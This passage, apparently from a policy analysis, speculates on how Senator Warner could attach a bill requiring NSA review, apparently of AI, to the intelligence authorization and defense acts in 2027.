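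If Warner becomes chairman of the Intelligence Committee, he could put such a bill in the intelligence authorization act, which his committee writes each year and Congress often attaches to the defense act. An NSA review would fit there better than general rules for AI companies, and committee members with security clearances could discuss the classified evidence. Warner would still need support from Republicans on his committee and from the defense act's negotiators, but he could start in the spring of 2027 and would have until December to get it.
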